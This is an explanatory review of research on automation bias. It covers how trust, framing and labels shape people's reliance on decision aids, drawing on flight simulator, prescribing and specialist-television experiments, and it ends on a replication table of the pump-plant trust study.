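# Automation bias: how trust in a system and the way it is introduced shape reliance on it

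## Automation bias, trust and reliance: the basic terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the system's errors. Psychologists began to describe it in the 1990s, from studies of pilots whose cockpit computers monitored engines and recommended actions. Hospitals, armed forces and public offices now use similar programs, known as decision support systems, which give advice but leave the decision to a person. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of the bias and still define it much as the aviation researchers did, as over-reliance on automated recommendations.

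The strength of the bias varies with workload, time pressure and many other factors, including how much the user trusts the system and how other people have framed it. Framing here means whatever a person sees or hears about a system before using it, such as its name, purpose, maker or accuracy.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A spelling checker can cause both. A writer might accept its suggestion and change an unusual surname that was spelled correctly (commission), or send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the checker did not underline it (omission). Similarly, a doctor using prescribing software might stop a suitable drug after a false interaction warning, or prescribe two drugs that interact because no warning appeared.

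Not every error that a person makes with a computer is automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both kinds of error to pilots using the computer's messages, or the lack of them, as a shortcut in place of their own watching and checking. This presupposes that the pilots had something else to check. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx point out that a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments show otherwise is biased, whereas a pilot with no contrary evidence to consult has merely received bad information. They also exclude operators whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. That exclusion is harder to defend, since they list workload among the factors that affect the bias.

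Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It means monitoring an automated process too little, typically because other tasks compete for attention. An operator can be complacent for a whole shift and make no error, if nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap, with attention central to each. Omission errors fall within the overlap, but commission errors fit less easily because the operator has noticed the message and acted on it, and has failed only to check it.

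### The early flight simulations

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two co-workers gave pilots a simulated engine fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who had it complied. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues then tested pilots of computerised airliners. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was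 not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The most informative of the early experiments had the advantage of comparing students who had an automated aid with students who did not. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched four gauges, pressing a button whenever one entered its red zone, and pressed another button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

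Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. For six of the events, the aid displayed nothing, so students could make omission errors. For another six, it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so they could make commission errors.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
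| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Later summaries of the early experiments give conflicting commission rates, and Skitka's text may have added to the confusion. It gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. In the data, 65% is the commission rate.

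The bottom two rows of the table matter as much as the top two. The aided students gained about eleven events where the aid was right and lost about six where it failed. Automation bias is therefore compatible with a net benefit, and in this experiment a user who ignored the aid would have done worse.

Skitka's group also tested remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs and averaged 3.25 commission errors out of six. Having a second crew member made no difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen or training students that they must check. Training that described the two kinds of error and people's tendency to make them reduced only commission errors, which averaged 2.59, against 3.84 after the ordinary training. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which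 is consistent with this result if "prevent" means "eliminate" rather than "reduce".

People who followed instructions that the gauges contradicted may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and given the computer more weight. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. Skitka tried to separate them with a paper scenario, in which 70 students read that a flight computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students made this choice 18 times, with each source's stated reliability ranging from 50% to 90%. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average score was 0.01. Students mostly went with whichever source had the higher figure. Skitka took this as evidence that the commission errors in the simulator came from not checking the gauges. It is decent evidence, but reading two percentages side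 by side is very different from steering with a joystick. The students in the simulator had also learned which source was more reliable, but only once, at the start.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

After the student experiment, participants estimated that the aid had been about 81% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. The true figure was 94% in each case. The students underrated the aid but still followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions, which suggests that following a system is not the same as thinking well of it.

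In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See drew the distinction between trust and reliance that most later work uses. They defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connected the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow.

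As Lee and See put it, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust has what Lee and See call low resolution when it barely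 changes even though a system gets much better or much worse. It lacks functional specificity when a person trusts every function of a system equally, even though some work well and others poorly.

Researchers disagree about how much of automation bias comes from overtrust. Parasuraman and Manzey treat both automation bias and complacency as responses to overtrust. Skitka and Mosier have put more weight on saving effort, arguing that people take the easy route whatever they believe about the computer's authority. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one of Skitka and Mosier's studies, a belief in the superiority of computers correlated only weakly with commission errors, while in earlier work, where all the information was visible, such a belief strongly predicted compliance. Belief may therefore matter most when checking is easy, while the desire to save effort may matter most when checking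 is hard.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, mainly its record of right and wrong outputs. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the task falls within what they intended.

Users seldom have good information about all three, so they fill the gaps by inference. Someone who has watched a navigation device pick sensible routes for months will probably assume that its method is sound without knowing anything about it, which is an inference from performance to process. A nurse who learns that a company designed a program specifically to read heart traces may expect it to read them accurately before seeing any results. The nurse is inferring performance from purpose. Experiments with "specialist"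 televisions and expert systems have directly tested whether people treat a stated purpose as evidence of performance.

It is often reasonable to infer from a system's purpose that it will perform well, because designers who set out to solve a problem usually do better at it than designers who did not. But the finished system may fall short of what its designers intended, or the user's task may differ from the one they had in mind. A label stating the purpose is also easy to print, and printing it does not change the system's accuracy.

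Purpose matters most at the beginning. Initial trust is the trust a person has before any experience of a system, so it cannot come from observed performance. It has to come from framing, the system's reputation (Lee and See's model includes gossip) and the person's general readiness to trust. After that, trust and reliance form a loop in the model. A person who relies on the system sees more of what it does, which changes the trust that guides the next decision to rely on it. Someone whose initial trust is too low to try the system may never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

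### Two senses of "mediator"

Saying that trust "mediates" the effect of framing on automation bias is ambiguous, because "mediates" has two meanings in this field and they support different claims.

In the automation-bias literature, an effect mediator is any factor that changes how strong the bias is. Jovchevski and colleagues, for example, write that the bias is "mediated by a variety of factors", including workload and time constraints. In statistics, a mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect, while a factor that only makes the effect larger or smaller is a moderator. If a framing misleads tired doctors more than rested ones, tiredness is a moderator rather than a mediator, because the framing did not make the doctors tired.

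An invented example shows what the statistical sense commits one to. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read that a program is a specialist tool or to read nothing about it. The specialist framing raises trust by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of trust goes with a rise of 5 percentage points in the following of wrong advice. The part of the effect that runs through trust is then 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points. If the framing raises the following of wrong advice by 6 points in total, the sum is

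total effect (6) = effect through trust (0.8 × 5 = 4) + effect by other routes (2).

The remaining 2 points need another explanation. Perhaps people who read "specialist" spend less time on each case, whatever they feel about the program.

The 5 is the least reliable number in this calculation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the framing, so the researchers can attribute the 0.8 and the total of 6 to the framing. But they didn't assign participants their levels of trust. The 5 comes from comparing people who happened to trust the program more with people who happened to trust it less, and those people may differ in other ways. For example, people who doubt their own ability might both trust the program more and follow it more, and the calculation would then count some of the effect of self-doubt as an effect of trust. If the true effect of a point of trust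 in the invented example were 2 percentage points, only 1.6 of the 6 would run through trust and 4.4 would come about in other ways, but the experiment would produce the same results.

Timing is a second difficulty, because Skitka's aided students filled in their questionnaire after the flights. Those who agreed that the aid helped them respond more accurately had made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), and so had those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). These correlations are strong, but we would also expect them if students who had relied on the aid all session then described it in terms that fitted their behaviour. Measuring trust before the advice arrives removes this problem but not the self-doubt problem. To remove both, researchers would need to change trust and nothing else, and it is hard to think of a way to do that without also changing how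 carefully people look.

### Why agreement is not bias

In that example, it matters that the advice was wrong. How often a person agrees with a system is the easiest measure of reliance to collect, but on its own it shows almost nothing about bias.

In another invented case, a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and Anna and Ben each agree with it 80% of the time. Anna uses the system perfectly, accepting all 80 correct answers and none of the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, which means he accepts 80% of the system's errors and rejects a fifth of its correct answers.

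Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this problem. They call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They call reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Good calibration does not guarantee this, because a person may know that a system is right 80% of the time without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

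Even counting how often people accept wrong advice overstates the bias, because some would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose Ben had answered each question before he saw the advice. On 6 of the 20 questions where the system was wrong, he had already chosen the same wrong answer. On the other 14 he was right at first, but on 10 of those he switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. Such changes from a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice are called negative switches, and they are the errors we can attribute to the advice.

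Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used such a sequential design, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. Four used a concurrent design, with the advice on view from the start (some studies used both). The sequential design isolates the switch, but it also makes people work out their own answer first, and failing to do so is the habit that defines automation bias. A count of negative switches may therefore understate the harm the same system would do in ordinary use, where the advice is already on the screen when the person starts.

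A control group removes the need to ask anyone for a first answer. Skitka's students without the aid faced the same six unannounced events as the students with it, so the difference between their miss rates, 3% and 41%, isolates the effect of having the aid. The design also captures omission errors, which a count of switches cannot do when there is no advice to switch to. The 65% commission rate has no such baseline, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions and the experiment did not count how often they would have pressed the same wrong button by accident.

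## A prescribing experiment with family doctors, and the factors that 74 studies point to

Researchers on medical software have seldom set out to measure automation bias as Skitka did. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims that also recorded what people did when the computer was wrong. Goddard (2012) gathered this evidence in a systematic review and then ran an experiment to fill some of the gaps, reporting both in a doctoral thesis from City University London, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*. A shorter version of the review, written with Roudsari and Wyatt, appeared in a medical informatics journal.

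Goddard searched five databases and found 13,821 records. Screening titles and abstracts left 467, of which 119 seemed relevant enough to read in full. The final 74 studies came mostly from health care and aviation, and their participants ranged from novices to experts. Goddard excluded papers on how to build such systems, as well as studies that reported only patient outcomes, because those studies can't show whether anyone followed wrong advice.

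### How often wrong advice leads to a wrong decision

Only four of the 74 studies were similar enough to pool. All four were in health care, and each had a control group that worked without the computer's output. In three, doctors read heart traces with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders.

When the computer was wrong, people who saw its output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people who didn't see it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

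The difference between the groups is 12 percentage points, so the result does not mean that the computer misled a quarter of the clinicians. Most of those who erred with the advice would have erred without it. The nursing study fits the question poorly because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, and orders are not advice. But its ratio was 1.31, so it hardly affects the pooled figure.

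Four other studies found negative switch rates of 6% (Friedman, 1999), 7% (Westbrook, 2005), 8% (Berner, 2003) and 11% (McKibbon, 2006). The systems also improved some answers. In Friedman's study, 12% of cases changed from wrong to right, and in Westbrook's, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

These rates are hard to interpret because they are shares of all cases and the researchers rarely reported how often the system was right. A rate of 6% could come from a very accurate system whose advice everybody follows or from an inaccurate one that nearly everybody ignores.

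### The factors, one by one

Goddard concluded that trust exceeding what a system can do was possibly the strongest driver of over-reliance on it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people are initially more inclined to trust an automated aid than a human one. There is also evidence that calling a system an expert rather than a novice increases trust in it. However, Goddard's ranking of trust rests largely on how many studies had examined it, which partly reflects researchers' interests and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

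Confidence in one's own judgement, by contrast, reduces reliance on automation. In three experiments in which people did several tasks at once, those who were surer of their own decisions relied less on the automation. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) gave doctors computer advice on skin lesions. The doctors changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases and accepted the advice more readily when they had been unsure.

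John Lee and Neville Moray combined these two factors in the 1990s. On their account, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, so trust alone does not predict whether they will use it. Suppose two doctors both rate their trust in a prescribing program at 4 out of 6. The first treats the condition every week and rates her confidence at 5, so she would keep her own prescription, while the second has not seen a case for years and rates his confidence at 2, so he would take the program's suggestion.

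On a strict reading of the trade-off, if a flattering description raises trust from 3 to 4, it changes the behaviour only of people whose confidence lies between 3 and 4. Anyone more confident ignores the program either way, and anyone less confident was already following it. Real decisions are surely less tidy, but the same description could plausibly have a large effect on one group of users and none on another.

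Experience in the task seems to offer some protection, because more experienced doctors are better at recognising wrong advice. Novices are misled more often, but they also gain the most when the advice is right, so it isn't clear that keeping the system from them would help. Experience with the system itself can teach users where it fails, but Bailey (2005) found that people who had grown familiar with a system monitored it less well.

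The usual argument is that heavy workload and time pressure leave people short of attention, so they let the computer do their checking. Several of the studies support this, including Sarter (2001) on time pressure. However, Xu (2007) found that people did better on harder trials, apparently because the difficulty made them look at the raw data more closely. In Prinzel (2005), the link between workload and poor monitoring depended on how prone to complacency a person already was.

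That proneness is one of several individual differences in the review. Another is decision style: some people habitually decide on very little information. A sense of responsibility may matter too. In two studies, people became more vigilant when the experimenters held them accountable for their decisions. In a third, holding people accountable made no difference, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people feel more accountable.

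Of these factors, designers have the most direct control over how advice is displayed. Berner and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. McGuirl (2006) found that people relied on a system more appropriately when its confidence figure changed with each piece of advice than when it showed a single overall figure. Sarter's study suggested that a display describing the situation misleads people less than one telling them what to do. A command removes a step at which the user might have noticed the error.

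### Twenty-six doctors and 520 prescriptions

For the experiment, Goddard built a website that showed British general practitioners (family doctors) 20 short written cases, each with a diagnosis. For each case, the doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. The site then displayed advice, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. In one case, a young man had an infected elbow after a fall. The correct advice was an antibiotic, and the wrong advice was an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, which would leave the infection untreated.

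For each doctor, the advice was wrong in six of the 20 cases (30%), chosen at random. The information page had warned the doctors that some of the advice might be incorrect. They could not reread a case after seeing the advice, so that a second look would not improve their answers. In a surgery, however, a doctor could compare the advice with the patient's details.

An agency emailed 3,005 doctors, but only 23 clicked through to the site. Even with personal contacts helping with recruitment, 26 doctors completed the study, against a target of 72. Goddard therefore had to drop a planned comparison of doctors with and without time pressure.

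The 26 doctors handled 520 cases in total, 364 with correct advice and 156 with wrong advice. They prescribed correctly in 262 cases (50.4%) before the advice and in 303 (58.3%) after it.

| Before advice | After advice | Cases | Share of all 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |

Negative switches occurred in 5.2% of the 520 cases, slightly below the 6 to 11% in the earlier studies. In 364 of those cases the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone, so Goddard also divided the 27 switches by the 156 cases with wrong advice, which gives 17.3%.

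Even that denominator is arguably too large, because only a doctor who starts with the right answer can switch away from it. If the doctors were right at first in about half of the 156 cases, as they were overall, then they started with about 79 right answers and switched away from about a third of them after wrong advice. The 5% measures the damage over a normal run of cases with this system. The 17% and the one third better reflect how people respond when the system fails, and are better for comparing systems of different accuracy.

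The doctors switched their answers at similar rates after correct and wrong advice. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 68 of the 364 cases with correct advice (19%), and a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of the 156 cases with wrong advice (17%). Their accuracy improved overall because the advice was right more often than they were. At the same two rates, a system that was right only about 48% of the time would produce no overall improvement.

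When a doctor first named the right drug but gave no dose, Goddard scored that answer as wrong if the doctor then adopted the correct dose from the advice, and as right if the doctor adopted a wrong one. This rule makes the advice look more influential, both in correcting answers and in introducing errors.

### What the doctors' trust does and does not explain

Before the cases, Goddard asked the doctors to rate their trust in decision support systems in general. After the last case, they rated their trust in the system they had just used.

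The 16 doctors who trusted such systems in general changed their answers about as often as the other ten, and made about as many negative switches. The comparison is rough, because six of those ten had no experience of such systems and Goddard counted them as low in trust. Leaving out those six did not change the result for switching overall.

The 18 doctors who trusted the specific system changed their answers significantly more often than the eight who did not. However, the experiment does not show that trust led doctors into error.

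Of the 117 changed answers, 68 were improvements and 27 were negative switches, so changing an answer is not in itself an error. Doctors who change their answers more often under a system that is right 70% of the time may well prescribe correctly more often. For negative switches alone, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Goddard gives a p-value of 0.07, which corresponds to a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14.

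As with Skitka's questionnaire, the doctors gave this rating after the task, so their behaviour may have shaped it. Other traits could also have affected both the rating and the behaviour. For example, doctors with fewer years in practice tended to change their answers more often (a correlation of −0.61 between years of experience and number of changes), and they may also have trusted the system more.

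These results do not show that trust is harmless, because with 27 negative switches across 26 doctors, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Distrust did not guarantee safety either. Four doctors wrote afterwards that they had found the advice unreliable, yet all four had changed some answers because of it, and two had made negative switches.

Goddard also tested the trade-off between trust and self-confidence by dividing the doctors into high and low groups on each. Doctors with high trust and low confidence changed the most answers, and those with low trust and high confidence changed the fewest, as Lee and Moray's account predicts. But only the effect of trust was statistically significant. There was no interaction, meaning that trust made about the same difference to confident and unconfident doctors, and Goddard concluded that the results did not support a trade-off.

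This seems too harsh. If reliance depends on trust minus confidence, each should have a separate effect, with no interaction between them. A more serious weakness is that the test used each doctor's average confidence, whereas doctors are thought to weigh trust against confidence in each case. Within cases, confidence clearly mattered. On a six-point scale, it averaged 3.76 before answers the doctors then changed and 4.5 before answers they kept. Asking doctors to rate their trust in each case too, as Goddard suggests, would allow a proper test.

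### Medical students and the drug reference they did not open

The family doctors' experiment had no group without advice and could not capture omission errors. An Australian experiment addressed both limitations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students in their final two years prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out.

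For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead, so a doctor could make an omission error, a commission error, or both.

| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
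| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The bottom row includes a baseline, which Skitka's 65% commission rate lacked. Without alerts, students rarely left out a safe medicine, so the false alert accounts for about 57 of the 64 percentage points. In the top row, incorrect alerts added 29 points to an error rate that was already close to half.

The students in this experiment read that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference built into the software. The alerts then failed in half of the scenarios that included them. Because every student read the same message, the experiment cannot show how much of the reliance came from it, but it does show that a warning and an easy way to check were not enough to prevent overreliance.

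The software also logged which pages of the drug reference the students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to examine directly how much the students checked. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were incorrect and 18% when they were correct. Students who made errors when the alerts were incorrect spent less of their time there, on average, than those who did not.

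Checking is therefore a good candidate for a statistical mediator between alerts and errors. The evidence is stronger for the link from alerts to checking than for the link from checking to errors. Each student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, so the alerts themselves must have reduced the checking. But the students chose how much to check, and those who checked more may have been more careful or knowledgeable in other ways.

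Checking did not always prevent the error. Among students who opened the page that would have exposed the missed danger, 46% still prescribed the medicine when the alerts were incorrect. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour the explanation that these students looked at the page without properly taking it in, though they could also have seen the contrary evidence and sided with the computer, which is the strong form of automation bias. With no alerts at all, 35% of those who opened the relevant page made the same error, so the students' difficulty in using the information explains much of the problem.

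The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that people over-rely on computers because they are overloaded. Lyell and colleagues had students prescribe eight medicines instead of three in some scenarios, and interrupted them with a dose calculation in others. Neither change increased automation bias. In a separate analysis from 2018, the researchers found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not. That makes sense if load reflects effort as well as demands, because a student who leaves the checking to the software has less to think about. However, the students had no time limit and no ward full of patients, so the result is weak evidence about doctors who want to check but don't have time.

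In hospitals, clinicians often seem to have the opposite problem. They override more than 90% of alerts about drug interactions, largely because there are so many and so few are useful, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of medication safety. The students saw at most one planned alert per patient, so each one probably influenced them more. A doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may still make omission errors by assuming that a prescription is safe when no alert appears.

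### What reviews from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer reviews cover machine-learning systems, many of which come with an explanation of their output. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They add knowledge of AI to the list of factors, as well as how hard the output is to verify and how complex the explanation is. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Spending more effort on verification reduced complacency, which is consistent with the Australian logs.

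In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) asked why some experiments find automation bias and others do not. By their count, nine studies found it and four did not. Most of the nine used either paid online workers, who judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend, or professionals doing tasks that were not part of their jobs. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

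Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no reason to try hard, which is plausible and a useful warning about cheap online experiments. But the comparison is rough. Their list of nine includes one study twice, and the groups they divide it into add up to ten. Experts working on familiar tasks also differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so it is unclear which of the two protects them. The protection is also incomplete. Goddard's participants were practising doctors writing prescriptions, and wrong advice still appears to have overturned about a third of their right answers, although no real patient was at risk.

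*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise concludes from a study of radiologists that experience weakens the bias without removing it. It also raises the concern that language models make the bias worse, because their fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors in their diagnoses. This shows that the bias occurs with language models, but researchers would have to give other doctors the same wrong advice in plainer words to find out whether fluency makes it worse.

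## Specialist televisions and expert systems: being told what a system is for

Even people with no experience of decision support systems, like six of Goddard's doctors, have usually been told a new system's name and what it is for before they use it. In several experiments, a few words of that kind changed what people thought of a system or how they treated it.

### Televisions with signs on them

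Around 1990, Stanford University communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They had people watch and rate short segments of television news and entertainment. According to a review of *The Media Equation*, their later book describing the work, some people saw all the segments on a set with a sign that read "news and entertainment television". Others saw the same news on a "news television" and the same entertainment on an "entertainment television". People who watched the specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

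The Stanford University News Service gives a slightly different account, in which the researchers told viewers that they normally used one set for news and the other, identical set for entertainment. It also reports the researchers' explanation that people think less of a "jack of all trades" than of a specialist, and that the viewers seem to have applied this rule to the televisions.

Television was a clever choice because the set doesn't affect how informative the news is. A program built only to read heart traces may read them better than a general medical program, so a doctor could be right to expect more of it, but a viewer has no similar reason to find the news more informative on a "news television".

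In the design the review describes, however, the groups differed in more than the signs, because the generalist group watched one set and the specialist group watched two. News may seem more serious when it doesn't share a screen with comedy, whatever the sign on the set. A third group, watching two sets both labelled "news and entertainment", would have settled this. The signs may also have hinted at the answers the researchers hoped for. Nobody had to act on what they saw, so the result concerns opinions of a system's output rather than reliance on it.

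Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, present the work as part of a series of 35 studies. They claim more generally that people apply the same social rules to computers and televisions as they do to one another, automatically and without noticing. They don't think people mistake machines for humans. Their participants knew that a computer has no feelings but were polite to it anyway. People rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

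If politeness leads people to rate a computer more highly when they answer on that computer, a system that collects its own ratings will tend to look more trusted than it is. Comparing two groups that answer by the same method, as the television experiment did, largely avoids this problem, because politeness should raise both groups' ratings about equally.

### From a label to an expectation

A label probably works by placing the system in a category, such as "specialist" or "expert", that people already have beliefs about. They usually believe that its members are good at the work in question, so they probably expect the same of the system before seeing anything it produces.

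Lee and See describe this as an analogical route to trust, and contrast it with an analytic route, in which a person weighs evidence about the system itself. The analogical route takes less effort, and people constantly use it to judge each other. Lee and See point out that people trust an engineer whose ability they know nothing about because of the education and regulation behind the title.

The television result suggests that the expectation also affects how people judge the output once they see it. If the same happens with advice, a doctor might accept an ambiguous recommendation from a "specialist" program but question the same recommendation from a general one. This would make the expectation harder to correct, because the user would be judging the system partly by its label.

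It is less clear whether the rule people apply is a social one, as Reeves and Nass think. People also know a good deal about products, including that a bread knife cuts bread better than a penknife does, and this knowledge would produce the same ratings without any social response. Lee and See's account of purpose is closer to this second explanation. They note that a machine has no intentions but embodies the intentions of its designers, so believing in its purpose amounts to believing something about the people who made it.

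The two explanations make different predictions. Reeves and Nass say that people can override a social response by thinking, but that this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or distracted. A label should therefore influence a busy user more than one with time to think. If people are instead drawing an ordinary conclusion about products, the effect should mostly vanish once they learn that the signs were assigned at random. The television experiment tested neither prediction.

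Lee and See warn that trust based on a category may collapse in abnormal situations, when the assurances that go with the category no longer hold. They cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts defined people's roles, and trust fell substantially once the contracts were gone.

Elsewhere in the same review, Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Since they group motives under purpose, this seems to be a contradiction. I think it can be resolved by distinguishing between knowing why something was made and only reading its label. A nurse who has learned from the designers of a heart-trace program which patients they had in mind can make sense of an odd result from an unusual patient, while one who has only read "specialist" on the box doesn't have this knowledge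 to draw on.

### The pump plant, and whether faith comes first

According to the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, trust in a couple develops in stages. Partners first learn to predict each other's behaviour, then come to see each other as dependable, and only later have faith that the other will be there in situations they haven't yet faced. In 1994 the engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines grows in the same order. On that view, a belief about what a machine is for should matter least at the beginning, because faith has to rest on a long record.

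In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested this with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Six male engineering students ran the plant, trying to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They could set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. After each session they rated several qualities of the pump and their overall trust in it. Muir and Moray looked at which quality best predicted overall trust at each stage.

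The order came out backwards. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and predictability came last.

Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that operators had read a description of the automation's purpose and so began with a high level of purpose-based trust. They therefore suggest treating performance, process and purpose as three kinds of information about a system, with no fixed order among them. Couples usually start with each other's behaviour because they can see it, while operators of a new machine often start with its purpose because they have a clear statement of it and hardly any record of the machine's performance. Lee and See compare this to temporary work groups, whose members have to trust each other's roles at once because they have no time to do otherwise.

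This account is sensible, but the pump experiment supports it less than its many citations suggest. All six operators learned what the controller was for, so there was no comparison group without a description. They also gave their ratings after using the plant and seeing the pump work. And faith in the pump could be the best predictor of trust even if every operator had little of it, because prediction depends on whether those with more faith also trusted the pump more.

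The question about faith was how far the pump would be able to cope with other states of the system in the future, which did not mention purpose either. Lee and See count faith as purpose-based trust because it depends on a partner's motives, but an operator could easily answer the question by extrapolating from how the pump had behaved so far.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice. In this version, milk heated to between 70 and 85 °C counted as pasteurised, cooler milk was recirculated, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. The first replication had 12 male students. The second had 12 engineering students, half of them women, to test whether the original result depended on an engineering background. Three students in the first replication and two in the second let the plant crash, leaving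 nine and ten for the analysis.

The table gives the share of the variation in overall trust that each quality accounted for (R², where 1 would be a perfect prediction).

| When students rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First replication** | | | |
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
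| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| In the main experiment, with an error-free pump | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| **Second replication** | | | |
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| After the first training session | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| After the last training session | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| In the main experiment, with an error-free pump | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

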